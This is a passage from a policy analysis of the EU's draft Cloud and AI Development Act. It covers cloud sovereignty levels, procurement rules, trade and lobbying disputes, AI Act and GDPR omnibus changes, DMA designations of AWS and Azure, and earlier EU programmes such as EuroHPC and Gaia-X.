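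Warso and Irion have the opposite concern, that the Commission could admit a country after the law has passed. A committee of national representatives could block such a decision, but Parliament could not. Warso and Irion want the Commission to hold a public consultation and publish its assessment of each condition. This would make a politically motivated decision easier to challenge, though it would not prevent one.

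### How governments would choose a level

Every government would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that. The government would first identify public activities that use the cloud and help preserve "public order". These could be in defence, justice, policing or border control, or in sectors covered by the EU's main cybersecurity law, such as health, energy and public administration. It would then assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could cause.

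Everything else would fall under level 1. The Commission would set the method for the assessments and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. This should limit the differences between countries, but only if the Commission is willing to confront a government over a specific service.

An authority would have up to 12 months to move an activity that needed a different service. Some authorities could avoid moving if their existing provider obtained recognition at the required level. An American provider could realistically do so at level 2, but at level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States. A year is short for moving a large system that depends on one provider's own tools, so meeting the deadline could cost more than switching gradually at the end of a contract.

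The exceptions in Article 30 would let an authority buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one met its needs and there was no reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would lead to "disproportionate cost". The article sets no threshold for a disproportionate price difference, so one ministry might refuse to pay 15% more while another accepted 50%.

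### Credit for European technology

The Union added value criteria would require public buyers comparing bids for innovative cloud services and AI systems to assess how far each bidder uses software and hardware designed or made in the EU, builds on European research, and strengthens the EU's supply chain. This duty would apply to contracts of any value, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a commentary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius.

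In the preamble, the European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for these criteria. That could matter more than it seems. Suppose a buyer gives 60 points for price, 45 for quality and 15 for European added value. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and the others get fewer in proportion:

Price points = 60 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

If an American company bids €1 million and gets no points for added value, a European company of equal quality that gets all 15 could charge €1.33 million and still tie. The European company would receive 45 points for price and 15 for added value, matching the American company's 60 points for price.

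Actual differences would be smaller because the criteria do not mention ownership. An American company could earn points by using European software, and a European one would lose points for using American chips. If the European bidder scored 10 and the American 5, the European could charge only about 9% more.

The draft also says the criteria must not be "decisive" for the award, but a few points can always decide a close contest. A losing bidder could then argue that the buyer broke this rule, so cautious authorities may give the criteria little weight.

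Another measure, Article 33, might help small companies by asking governments to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized businesses. On the 2030 figures, that would be about €11 billion a year for cloud services alone. But this is only an objective, and governments could meet it by buying Amazon's services through small resellers.

#### Sharing, joint buying and open source

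Sharing capacity at cost through the EuroCloud Federation would make better use of publicly owned machines, but every hour shared would replace one that a private supplier, European or American, could have sold.

A European provider that won one of the Commission's joint contracts could gain customers in many countries without bidding separately in each. But if the contracts were very large, only the biggest companies might be able to bid.

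Article 41 has "open source first" in its heading, but it only requires governments to encourage the use of open-source components. An authority could still choose proprietary software without explaining why.

### A ministry's website and police records

Suppose an interior ministry needs cloud services for a public website and a police database. The website gives opening hours and travel advice. The database holds criminal records and evidence, and officers need it day and night.

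| Step | Public website | Police records |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The government finds no effect on public order | The government finds an effect on public order |
| Required level | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Possible suppliers | Any recognised provider, including Amazon | American companies could bid at level 2 but not at level 3 |
| Credit for European technology | Probably none, because ordinary hosting is not innovative | Only if the service is innovative, such as AI that searches case files |
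| If the present provider does not qualify | The ministry needs another provider or an exception | The ministry has up to 12 months to move |

The level chosen for the police records would determine whether European companies had to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for the contract. At level 3, they would compete mainly with one another. The website would probably stay with its current provider.

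Under Article 30, however, authorities "whose activities" affect public order may buy only services at level 2 or above. Read literally, this would require the ministry to use level 2 for its website as well, because it also runs the police database. The drafters probably did not intend this, since Article 29 assigns levels to activities rather than to whole authorities. But the literal reading would greatly increase demand for level 2 services, so Parliament and the Council should clarify the wording.

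A website can also become more sensitive over time. If the ministry added a form for reporting crimes, the form would collect victims' personal details. The government might then have to assign the form to a higher level, and the ministry might find it simpler to run the form as a separate service.

### What European suppliers could expect to sell

The impact assessment's assumptions about the four levels allow a rough estimate of demand in 2030.

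| Level | Share of public demand | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | €31.4 billion |
| 2 | 20% | €9.0 billion |
| 3 | 9% | €4.0 billion |
| 4 | 1% | €0.4 billion |

Levels 3 and 4 together would be worth about €4.5 billion a year. European providers would win some of this business without the law. If they already held 15% of it, as they do of the whole market, the rules would bring them about €3.8 billion in new sales. That would raise their revenue of roughly €48 billion by 8% and their market share from 15% to about 16%.

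This would be useful income for companies such as OVHcloud, especially if contracts lasted several years and helped them borrow. European providers would still be far from the Commission's 30% target.

The size of the reserved market depends heavily on how national governments assign the levels. If they moved everything in the table's level 2 to level 3, the market would grow to €13.4 billion. If they used level 2 for everything except the most critical 1%, it would shrink to about €0.4 billion.

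The European Commission also expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements. For example, a bank might prefer a service that an auditor had already approved for police records. This is plausible, but banks could still choose on price and features, and many already have long contracts with American providers.

### Are the rules discriminatory?

CCIA argues that the draft excludes trusted companies because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised. It expects customers to have less choice and European suppliers to get an "artificially reserved share of demand". It also warns that 27 governments could restrict the market in 27 different ways.

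The objection is correct for levels 3 and 4, which treat providers differently according to who controls them. But CCIA overstates the problem when it says that no international provider could meet the framework's requirements. Levels 1 and 2, which cover 90% of expected public demand, would be open to the 59 non-EU providers that officials counted. The warning about fragmentation is also only partly right. Governments would choose the levels, but the criteria for each level and the recognition of services would be the same across the EU.

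CCIA wants technical security criteria instead of rules about a provider's origin. Encryption can protect stored data from a foreign order if only the customer holds the key. But most services must decrypt data to work with it, and encryption cannot stop a provider from closing an account. Technical measures can therefore replace some of the ownership rules, but not those meant to prevent providers from cutting off service.

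The rules may conflict with the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, under which the EU and the United States open many public contracts to each other's companies. The agreement allows exceptions necessary to protect public order, as long as they are not a disguised restriction on trade. The Commission relies on this exception, which is why "public order" appears so often in the draft.

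The draft's industrial aims weaken that defence. One of its official objectives is to increase European providers' market share, which a government challenging the law could cite as evidence of protectionism. The Commission has a strong case for police and defence systems. The added value criteria would be harder to defend, because the agreement generally forbids buyers from favouring domestic content in the contracts it covers, and using European software does not in itself protect public order.

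#### The €115 billion estimate

An industry-backed report estimates that the sovereignty rules would cost up to €115 billion over a decade. That figure is a maximum, and its source has an interest in a high estimate, but readers can check it against the Commission's own numbers.

If public bodies paid the 15% premium that officials found for Amazon's sovereign services on everything at levels 3 and 4, the extra cost at 2030 spending levels would be:

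€4.5 billion × 15% × 10 years = €6.7 billion

The officials estimate that moving applications would add €3–15 billion, bringing the total to about €10–22 billion. A total of €115 billion would require something close to their extreme case, in which authorities spend €86.3 billion to move every application that needs level 2 or above. Paying 15% more for all those services would add about €20 billion, for a total of roughly €106 billion.

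That case is unlikely, because many authorities could keep an American provider at level 2. But the 12-month deadline for moving makes high costs more likely than the officials' central estimate suggests. Costs would also rise if the Commission extended the rules to private companies. The €115 billion figure better describes the cost of a very strict version of the law than the likely cost of this one.

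### Would the rules change enough?

Warso and Irion expect the draft to preserve the status quo, and the small gain in market share calculated above supports their prediction. They want governments to use their purchasing power to reduce dependence on foreign providers as well as to manage the risks.

Their main target is the public order test. A government considers how sensitive the data is only after it has found that an activity helps to preserve public order. Activities that fail this test, about 70% of the total, go to level 1 regardless of how sensitive their data is. School records may be an example, because they can contain information about children's health and family problems, but education is not among the sectors listed in Article 29.

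They also fear that the levels could limit what authorities may require. The draft says that authorities outside the public order category "shall use" level 1 services. A school authority could choose a level 3 service, because that service would also meet the level 1 criteria. But if the authority required level 3 in a tender, an excluded bidder might argue that the authority had no right to ask for more than level 1.

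Warso and Irion therefore want to remove the public order test or define it broadly, and to let authorities require higher levels for other activities. They also want buyers to use several providers by default, and governments to put open-source software first. An authority that can move its work between providers depends less on each of them, whatever their nationality.

The Commission's best reply is that, without the public order test, excluding American companies would be much harder to justify under the WTO agreement. A broad definition would also weaken the justification, because the exception becomes less convincing as the definition covers more ordinary services. The proposals to use several providers and open-source software avoid this problem because neither depends on where a supplier comes from. They may therefore be easier to defend, though running two systems costs more than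 running one.

Warso and Irion also argue that Annex II does not clearly protect all customer data. It limits how data generated by a service can be used to train AI outside the EU's control, but it does not expressly stop a European provider from training its own models on a ministry's files. They propose banning such training unless the public body agrees. The ban would be simple to add and would not favour either side of the argument about ownership.

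### Pressure from Washington

The US government's opposition to European technology rules began before CADA. Marcelin writes that Washington has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital laws, and cites a February 2025 directive in which President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure concerned EU digital policy in general, so it is evidence of how Washington might respond to CADA but not of a position on the draft.

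The American government has more at stake in the purchasing rules than in faster permits, which American companies could also use. It could bring a WTO case, threaten tariffs or ask for recognition under Article 18. Because the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, it could face pressure to relax the level 3 conditions in return for concessions on other issues.

This is one reason Warso and Irion want an independent board of national authorities to coordinate the system. Such a board would have less to gain from a trade deal. But governments may be unwilling to let it make decisions that affect relations with an ally, and its members could face pressure from their own governments.

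### Amendments and lobbying in autumn 2026

Members of Parliament wanted both more control over essential technologies and help for European companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). In their draft report, the co-rapporteurs said they sought a balance between "a robust sovereignty framework and openness towards the market".

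Cattan, who supports their changes, writes that they would close loopholes, make risk assessments more consistent and strengthen audits without disadvantaging European firms. Authorities would have to justify choosing closed software, which comes close to the rule Warso and Irion want. The Commission would also have to help maintain essential open-source software. This support could matter as much as the purchasing rule, because many public systems depend on programs maintained by a few volunteers.

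The co-rapporteurs also want private companies' obligations to be closer to those of public bodies. Under the Commission's draft, private firms in critical sectors may assess their own cloud risks, and the Commission could make this compulsory by delegated act. Cattan sees no reason to exempt private companies from further obligations, given their growing role in society and the risks their activities may carry.

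This change could have the largest effect on European suppliers. Private customers account for 86% of the cloud market. If 5% of their demand required level 3, that share would be worth almost €14 billion in 2030, three times the public demand at levels 3 and 4. The requirement would also impose much of the cost on companies that compete internationally. CCIA objects and wants Parliament and the Council to examine any extension through the full legislative process, which is reasonable for a decision of this size.

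Connect Europe, the telecoms operators' association, wants public demand to create "real market opportunities" for European providers, including some of its members. But telecoms companies are also private firms in a critical sector, so they could have to buy more expensive services themselves. The association asks for ambitious but proportionate sovereignty rules and lists indirect effects on private companies among its concerns.

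The German digital industry association Bitkom, whose members include subsidiaries of American companies, takes a middle position. Its paper *Cloud & AI Development Act* supports the four levels but calls for objective, verifiable criteria and openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework". Deciding which partners to trust is difficult. American companies will remain outside level 3 if its conditions stay strict, but if Parliament and the Council relax them enough to admit those companies, European providers will lose most of the business that the draft would reserve for them.

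## How much of the new policy is still regulation

Most of the lobbying over CADA concerns who may sell cloud services to public authorities. Companies would probably not fight so hard over those rules if the draft were mainly a construction programme, though rules can also be used to build an industry.

### What the Commission thinks the older laws lack

In the memorandum, the European Commission explains what each of the EU's earlier digital laws leaves out. The Data Act opens a path away from foreign providers but "does not build the road" to a more sovereign European cloud sector. The Digital Markets Act keeps the market fair but does not promote sovereign services. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The main cybersecurity law makes cloud providers more trustworthy but does nothing to increase the use of their services.

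Unlike these laws, CADA therefore aims to influence who supplies the technology. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) called the proposal "more than just a regulatory measure" for a similar reason. The new aim adds to the old ones, and the Commission does not describe the older laws as mistakes. It calls the Data Act an "enabler" of CADA, since a European provider can win over Amazon's customers only if those customers are free to leave.

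Cattan traces the draft's "AI first" principle to a 2016 letter by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and thinks the Commission is "falling into Big Tech's trap" by adopting it. The AI Act was already meant to encourage the use of AI by making people more willing to trust it. Under CADA, governments would promote AI directly, which changes the emphasis more than the goal.

### Two legal bases

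The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and each power has limits. CADA relies on Articles 114 and 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 114, on common rules for the single market, is also the basis of the Data Act, the Digital Markets Act and most of the AI Act. The GDPR is based on a separate article about data protection. Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate business. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. The EU may also use the article to prevent future obstacles to trade, but only if they are likely to arise.

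Article 173(3), the industrial policy power, lets the EU support what national governments do to make industry more competitive, such as helping companies adapt to change, encouraging them to cooperate and making better use of research. The EU could use it to pay for a research programme or a network of advice centres, but not to set the same permit deadline for all 27 countries, because the article excludes harmonising national laws. The treaty also rules out using its industry chapter for measures that could distort competition, so Article 173(3) would be a poor basis for reserving contracts for European companies.

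According to the preamble, the Leadership Initiatives fall under Article 173(3), the EU's industrial policy power, while the measures on computing capacity and resilience fall under Article 114, which the EU has long used to regulate markets. If all of Title II falls under Article 173(3), that power is the basis for only seven of the draft's 42 substantive articles, and Article 114 is the basis for the other 35.

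The single-market argument is strong for the assurance levels, because without them a provider that had passed a French sovereignty test might need to pass a different one in Italy. The argument is weaker for the acceleration zones. A data centre in Spain does not need a Polish permit, so differences between the two countries' permit procedures hardly prevent it from serving Polish customers. The Commission can reply that the differences distort investors' choice of location, but if someone challenged the law, a court might want more evidence of that.

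The EU's lack of other policy tools may help to explain why its industrial policy contains so many rules. A national government that wants a cloud industry can cut taxes, buy shares in companies or pay for data centres. The EU has little power over taxes, and its budget is only about 1% of the size of its economy. Under Article 114, however, it can oblige 27 governments to act and leave most of the cost to them.

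### Sorting the draft's articles

The next table classifies each of the 42 substantive articles by its main effect. It leaves out the six articles on subject matter, definitions and final provisions.

| Main effect | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and supervision | 7, 15–28, 31 | 16 |
| Public purchasing and shared public services | 29, 30, 32–44 | 15 |
| Funding, computing time and other support | 3–6, 8, 9, 14 | 7 |
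| Easier permits | 10–13 | 4 |

Some articles could go in more than one row. Article 29 imposes a duty to assess risks, but the result determines which cloud services an authority may buy. Articles 10 to 13 impose duties on governments that are meant to help developers. Moving Articles 34 to 40, on the EuroCloud Federation and joint purchasing, to the support row would change the count most. It would double that row to 14 articles, a third of the total, but rules would still outnumber support by two to one.

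Counting articles makes the draft look more regulatory than it is. Thirteen of the 16 articles in the first row set up a single system, the assurance levels, which needs separate provisions on matters such as audits and penalties, whereas a €10 billion subsidy could fit in one sentence. However, none of CADA's seven support articles specifies an amount of money.

Who has to follow the rules matters more than how many rules there are. The GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act mainly regulate companies. Most of CADA's duties fall on governments and public bodies, which would have to write strategies, designate zones, issue permits on time, assess risks and change what they buy. A cloud company with no public customers could ignore CADA's assurance levels but would still have to comply with the GDPR.

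CADA would mostly regulate the state in order to develop an industry. This differs substantially from the older digital laws, even though the legal tool is the same. It would also reach some private companies. Data centre operators would have to supply some extra information under Article 15, and the Commission could make risk assessments compulsory for private companies in critical sectors.

### The AI Act's new deadlines

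In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a pair of draft laws to simplify the EU's digital rules. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

Those duties now apply to stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They apply to AI built into products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delays was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is reasonable, because it is hard to test a product properly without knowing what the test should contain.

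The delay still has a lasting effect because it increases the number of systems exempt from the new requirements. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and use it for years without the supplier having to meet the requirements.

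The EU also made parts of the AI Act stricter. The amendments add new prohibited uses and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duty to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way took effect in August for new systems. Suppliers of older systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

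The National Law Review warned companies not to see the changes as a broad pause in AI regulation. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have an interest in that message, but the new bans and the marking duty support it. The EU has postponed the most demanding part of the AI Act without abandoning it. A second postponement would be much stronger evidence of a retreat, especially if the standards were ready by then.

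### The GDPR under the digital omnibus

The other half of the omnibus covers data protection, cookies and cyber incident reporting. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, so the GDPR had not changed.

The Commission presented its amendments as technical and promised to maintain the level of protection for fundamental rights, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. But the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb called the GDPR changes "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", as Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported.

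The most disputed change concerned what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and gives the records to an AI developer. The Commission's wording would have made it easier for the developer to argue that the records were not personal data when it held them. If that argument succeeded, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of the records, even though the hospital could still identify every patient.

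National governments rejected this change. Their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the GDPR's present definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, had warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

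The governments did accept other changes that would help AI developers. Under their version, companies could use sensitive personal data to develop and run AI systems in some circumstances, with more safeguards than the Commission had proposed. The governments also want targeted exemptions for scientific research and fewer cookie banners (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

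noyb's *AI* (2026) condemned the result as "massive loopholes for AI". In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had made almost the opposite complaint about an earlier Council text. It objected that the Council was shortening the law but giving more power of interpretation to regulators who already read it too strictly. Both criticisms could turn out to be right. A company might gain a new permission on paper and then find that its value depended on what a regulator considered an adequate safeguard.

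Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations can begin, and it could restore some of the Commission's changes or remove more of them. The Commission's proposals show which parts of the GDPR it wanted to relax, but the EU has not yet relaxed them.

### Amazon and Microsoft under the Digital Markets Act

On 18 November 2025, the day before it presented the omnibus, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act. Two concerned whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers. The third examines whether the Act is suited to cloud computing.

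Neither AWS nor Azure met the Digital Markets Act's usual numerical test, which includes 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with other businesses, which makes individual users difficult to count. But the Commission may designate a company below the thresholds as a gatekeeper if an investigation finds it has a lasting position as an important gateway to customers.

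The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that the two services are the largest in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. It adds that their proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave and that heavy investment in AI is strengthening their position. The companies have six months to comply, until early June 2027, and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they do not.

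The practical effect is still uncertain. Amazon and Microsoft will have to let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time, and will not be allowed to restrict switching between software that runs on their clouds. This might make it easier for a business to combine Azure with another company's database or move to a European provider. But Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other duties were written with the cloud in mind. The third investigation is still open, and its outcome could show whether the rules need to change.

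The designations are strong evidence that Europe is still regulating. The Commission chose to extend a 2022 law to a new market six months after announcing a turn towards industrial policy, even though the numerical thresholds did not require it to act.

The EU is easing some of its older rules for companies that develop AI, including American ones, while using others to add duties for the two largest cloud providers. Regulation is therefore still expanding where the Commission thinks it serves competition. Both changes could help European technology companies, the first by lowering their costs and the second by making it easier to win customers from Amazon and Microsoft.

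### What Europe tried to build before

The EU and its governments were already trying to build computing infrastructure and a cloud industry years before CADA. Their results were mixed.

#### EuroHPC

The Commission proposed the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in January 2018, when none of the world's ten fastest supercomputers was in the EU. The EU and national governments agreed to buy machines together. In 2022 LUMI, in Finland, became the world's third fastest, and Leonardo, in Italy, later ranked fourth. Germany's JUPITER followed in 2025.

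EuroHPC is the clearest success among the earlier programmes. It gave European researchers supercomputers that few countries could have afforded alone. However, it did little to reduce dependence on foreign technology, because the main chips in LUMI come from AMD and those in Leonardo and JUPITER from Nvidia, both American companies. EuroHPC served mainly scientists at first, but the EU changed its rules in 2024 to let it set up AI factories for start-ups and other companies.

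#### Gaia-X

German and French ministers presented Gaia-X in June 2020 as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign clouds. Its founders wanted it to get many providers to follow common standards, not to own data centres itself. Customers would then be able to combine the providers' services and move between them as if using one large cloud.

The association that runs Gaia-X admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Huawei. Supporters of the decision thought common standards would be of little use if the largest providers ignored them. Critics feared that these companies would weaken a project meant to offer an alternative to them, and the French provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021.

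Gaia-X has produced technical standards and a system of labels, the highest of which requires European control. But no large European rival to the American cloud providers grew out of it, and European providers' market share has not risen since 2022. The labels are an important precedent for CADA's assurance levels, but they are voluntary, so a provider could work to earn one and find that few customers asked for it.

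#### The joint cloud project

EU law normally restricts subsidies that distort competition between member states. It makes an exception for "important projects of common European interest", in which several governments support research or infrastructure that the market would not pay for. In December 2023 the Commission approved one for cloud computing, known as IPCEI-CIS. Seven governments could provide up to €1.2 billion, and they expected companies to add €1.4 billion. The 19 participants include SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

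They are developing software that spreads computing tasks across different providers and across sites close to users. The Commission expected the first major result, an open-source design that others could use, by the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the project. The project is limited by its size, though, since its €2.6 billion, spread over several years, is roughly what Google spent on data centres in one month in the third quarter of 2025.

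#### The 2023 Chips Act

The Chips Act is the closest precedent for CADA. Both rest on Articles 114 and 173(3) and include a market-share target. The EU wanted to raise its share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030.

The EU will almost certainly miss its target of a 20% share of the global chip market by 2030. In 2024 the Commission forecast a share of 11.7%, and in April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that 20% was very unlikely. Three months later the American chipmaker Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered almost €10 billion in subsidies.

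The act still brought in investment, and companies are building factories that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Europe's production can grow considerably without its share rising much, because the United States and Asian countries are also expanding theirs. European cloud providers similarly grew between 2017 and 2022 without gaining much market share, and the same pattern could keep them from reaching the Commission's 30% target.

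The four programmes suggest that the EU builds most reliably when public authorities order something and pay for it. EuroHPC bought supercomputers this way. The Chips Act depended on private companies' investment plans, and Gaia-X depended on customers being willing to ask for its standards. Four cases in different industries cannot prove a rule, but the pattern is relevant to CADA because most of its measures for data centres also depend on private investors.

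### The case for a real break

The best evidence that 2026 is a turning point is the plan to make public authorities choose cloud services partly based on who controls them. Gaia-X offered labels that buyers could ignore, and IPCEI-CIS paid companies to develop technology without promising them customers. CADA would create demand by law, so a European provider could invest in a level 3 service knowing that some public bodies would have to buy at that level.

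CADA would also break with the older digital laws' neutrality about a company's nationality. The GDPR applies equally to companies in Lyon and California, and the Digital Markets Act selects companies by their market position. Under CADA, two equally secure services could get different grades because one has an American parent company. Governments failed for years to agree on such a rule for the cloud certificate, so it is a significant political change that the Commission has now proposed one.

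Within two months of proposing CADA, the EU postponed the AI Act's central duties. The two measures have separate origins, but together they suggest that the Commission now worries more about Europe lacking an AI industry than it did when it drafted the AI Act.

### The case for continuity

Nearly every tool in CADA has a predecessor. The articles on research and AI would mostly reorganise what the EU already has, such as its innovation hubs, research programmes and supercomputers, to focus on AI.

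CADA's permit rules also have a precedent in the Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, which gave factories for clean technology, such as solar panels and batteries, single contact points and permit deadlines. That act also let governments designate acceleration areas and added a test of dependence on foreign suppliers to some public purchasing. CADA applies much of the same model to data centres and cloud services. On this view, the EU turned to industrial policy for chips and clean energy before it did so for the cloud.

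In October 2020, EU governments signed a declaration promising to build the next generation of European cloud services together. They have had six years to act on it, so a sceptic could reasonably treat a new announcement as one more promise until it is funded.

CADA mostly extends or copies earlier programmes for permits, research and computing time, which supports the argument for continuity. Its public purchasing rules are stronger evidence of a break, but Parliament and the Council have not adopted them. If they removed the requirement to buy recognised services, the assurance levels would become voluntary labels, much like those of Gaia-X.
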